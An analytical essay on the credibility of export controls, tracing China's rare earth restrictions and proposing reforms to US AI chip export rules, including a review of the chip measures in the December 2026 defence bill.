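In July 2010, China cut its rare earth export quota for the year to about 40 percent below the 2009 level. In September, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, Japan arrested the captain, and Japanese traders reported that shipments from China had stopped. Beijing denied imposing an embargo, and scholars still disagree about how complete the stoppage was. The prices of some rare earths rose roughly tenfold by mid-2011.

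Customers reacted quickly. Japanese manufacturers learned to use less of the scarce metals, and in 2011 a Japanese trading company and a state agency put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian miner. Over the following decade, Japan's dependence on China for rare earths fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro et al., 2025) used patent and trade records and found that the Chinese restrictions led to a surge of innovation outside China, and to higher exports, in the industries that used rare earths most heavily. *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (Gholz, 2014) argued that market responses had removed most of China's power within a few years.

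That conclusion came too early. Prices had fallen most of the way back by 2013. China lost a WTO case over the quotas in 2014 and abolished them in 2015, and Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt that June. Ten years later China still refined about nine tenths of the world's supply, and its new licensing requirements stopped car factories within weeks. Even Japan, which had tried hardest to diversify, was among the countries most affected by the later controls.

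Uncertainty pushed customers away from Chinese suppliers, but it also discouraged investment in alternative ones. A new mine needs high prices for many years, and an investor who has seen China cut supply and then release it knows that prices may fall just as the mine opens. China would encourage the most competitors by keeping supply permanently tight, fewer by alternating between scarcity and plenty, and the fewest by keeping supply permanently open.

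Beijing may find this harder to repeat, because governments have begun to shield investors from the risk. In July 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials, which now runs the old Molycorp mine, a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main product. If other governments do the same on a large scale, a Chinese price collapse will no longer bankrupt alternative suppliers. Beijing would then have more to gain from convincing buyers that its supply is safe before they switch to other suppliers.

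### Five ways to make rules steadier

Notice periods are the simplest reform, but they give buyers time to stockpile. BIS could limit this by capping the orders each buyer can complete during the notice period at its average purchases over the previous year. It would also need to keep to the dates it announces. In October 2023, it gave Nvidia a month's notice and then cut it to six days.

Scheduled reviews would confine ordinary changes to a known date, with an exception for emergencies. If BIS could stop an order that takes six months to deliver at any time, with a 3 percent chance each month, the order would have about a 17 percent chance of failing (1 − 0.97⁶). With a review every October, an order placed in November would arrive before the next review, barring emergencies, while one placed in July would still be pending in October. The total risk over the year might be no lower, but buyers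 could arrange their contracts around it, and Washington would not surprise Xi with a chip rule in the week of a summit. Buyers would hurry to order before each review, as they did before the autumn rules of the Biden years. The emergency exception is the weak point, because using it routinely would make the schedule meaningless.

Keeping a list of security controls out of trade talks would protect the credibility of those controls. The Board of Trade covers non-sensitive goods, which already implies such a division, but nobody has agreed where the line falls. If Washington decides alone, a president who wants a deal can move an item across the line, as Trump did with the H200. The division would also weaken Washington's bargaining position. Washington most wants magnets from Beijing, and in London it got shipments moving by lifting export controls. If China put rare earths on its own security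 list, the United States would have more credible controls but would lose its best means of obtaining magnets. Washington could reasonably wait until it has other suppliers before proposing the division.

Tying export limits to the performance of the best chip on sale would keep them from becoming outdated. The threshold of 4,800 points was about 30 percent of the score of Nvidia's best chip in 2022, the H100, but is about 13 percent of the B200's. Because BIS did not change the threshold, the control became much stricter relative to what Americans could buy. A limit fixed at 30 percent of the best chip's score would now be 10,800 points, which would exclude the H200 but allow a chip four and a half times as powerful as the H20.

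Everyone could foresee how such a limit would change, and officials would not have to argue over every new product. But Nvidia would know that each faster chip it released would raise China's allowance, whatever China had done in the meantime. Such a limit resembles the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected in 2022. The House Select Committee's proposal to stay slightly ahead of what China can mass-produce avoids that problem, but it requires officials to agree on how many good chips Huawei makes, and Huawei has surprised them before.

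Congress could also write the limits into law. A statute is harder to reverse than anything BIS issues, so limits set this way can remain in force after the reasons for them have gone. In 1997 Congress made the president wait 180 days after notifying it before raising the limit on computers that companies could export freely to countries such as China. Two years later an ordinary desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, exceeded the limit for some destinations. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. In a harsher case cited by Khawam, the defence act for 1999 reclassified commercial satellites as weapons. European makers began to sell satellites without American parts, and Congress did not allow the president to undo the change until 2013.

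### The chip bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress is now close to trying this with AI chips. In July, lawmakers were adding three China measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 8 December, Representative Mike Rogers released a new text (US House of Representatives, 2026, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). The House could vote within days, and the bill would then need Senate approval and the president's signature.

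| Measure | What it would do | Position on 8 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress power over exports of advanced chips | In the defence bill, with an 18-month ban on Blackwell sales to China |
| MATCH Act | Push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment | In the defence bill, in a softened form |
| Chip tracking | Make businesses track their chips, to stop smuggling | In the defence bill |
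| Remote access | Make the Commerce Department require licences for renting AI chips | In the defence bill |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority over Chinese ones | Dropped from an earlier defence bill |

The description of the Blackwell ban and the remote access clause comes from an interview with McGuire about the text in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The January committee version would have banned Blackwell for at least two years, according to *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

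The three measures gained support after the revelations about Jensen Huang and Megaspeed. Democrats had also been pressing. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer joining Warren and Kim to challenge the president's dealings with Xi during the September visit. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) cites a survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute, which found that 57 percent of Americans support strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent oppose them.

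The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June version of the OVERWATCH measure, shows how lawmakers tried to deal with redesigned chips. It sorts chips into two groups. BIS would have to refuse every licence for the more powerful group. For the other group, BIS would have to send Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it, so that Congress could pass a resolution against the sale. A chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 would fall into the banned group at a much lower score than an older chip.

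| Chip | Performance score | Result under the June text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Notice to Congress, because of its fast memory |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | Notice to Congress |
| An identical chip first marketed in 2027 | about 15,800 | Banned |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | Banned |

Nvidia could no longer build a new chip just under the limit of 21,000 points. It could still build one just under 2,400, as it did with the H20, but that chip would need a licence and a notice to Congress if it had fast memory. Nvidia would still have an incentive to design chips just under a limit, but those chips would be worth less to China.

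Congress would find it hard to block individual sales, because a president can veto a resolution and Congress would then normally need two thirds of both houses. Khawam counts about 300 attempts to stop arms sales under the law that served as the model, and none succeeded. The 30-day period would mainly bring the decision into public view. Khawam would prefer this procedure to a ban for the most powerful chips as well, because it can adapt to new circumstances, whereas a ban stays in force until Congress acts again.

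The June text matters for trust because it would have limited Washington's ability to loosen chip controls but not to tighten them. BIS could not have loosened the definitions until 24 months after the government had given Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, and then only with a finding that national security would not suffer. BIS could still have used its ordinary powers to add restrictions. The text would also have cancelled every existing licence for the covered chips, including those for the H200, on the day it became law. Chinese buyers with American licences would have suddenly lost them under a measure meant to settle the policy.

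Such a law would make American refusals more credible, but not American assurances. Thomas Schelling argued that negotiators who truly cannot give way are in a stronger position than those who only say they can't. A president whom Congress has forbidden to sell Blackwell can decline Xi's request without offending him, and if Beijing has been turning down the H200 in the hope of something better, it would have one less reason to wait. But the president would also have less to offer, and Beijing might doubt any promise on chips that Congress could block.

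The tracking measure could unintentionally reduce the remaining sales to China. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 partly because American lawmakers had proposed location checks. If the requirement becomes law and relies on hardware in the chip, Chinese officials will have a much stronger reason to keep Nvidia's products out.

If Trump signs the bill in December and the 18 months run from then, the Blackwell ban will lapse in June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office. Beijing, Huawei and Nvidia would all know in advance when the ban would be up for debate again.
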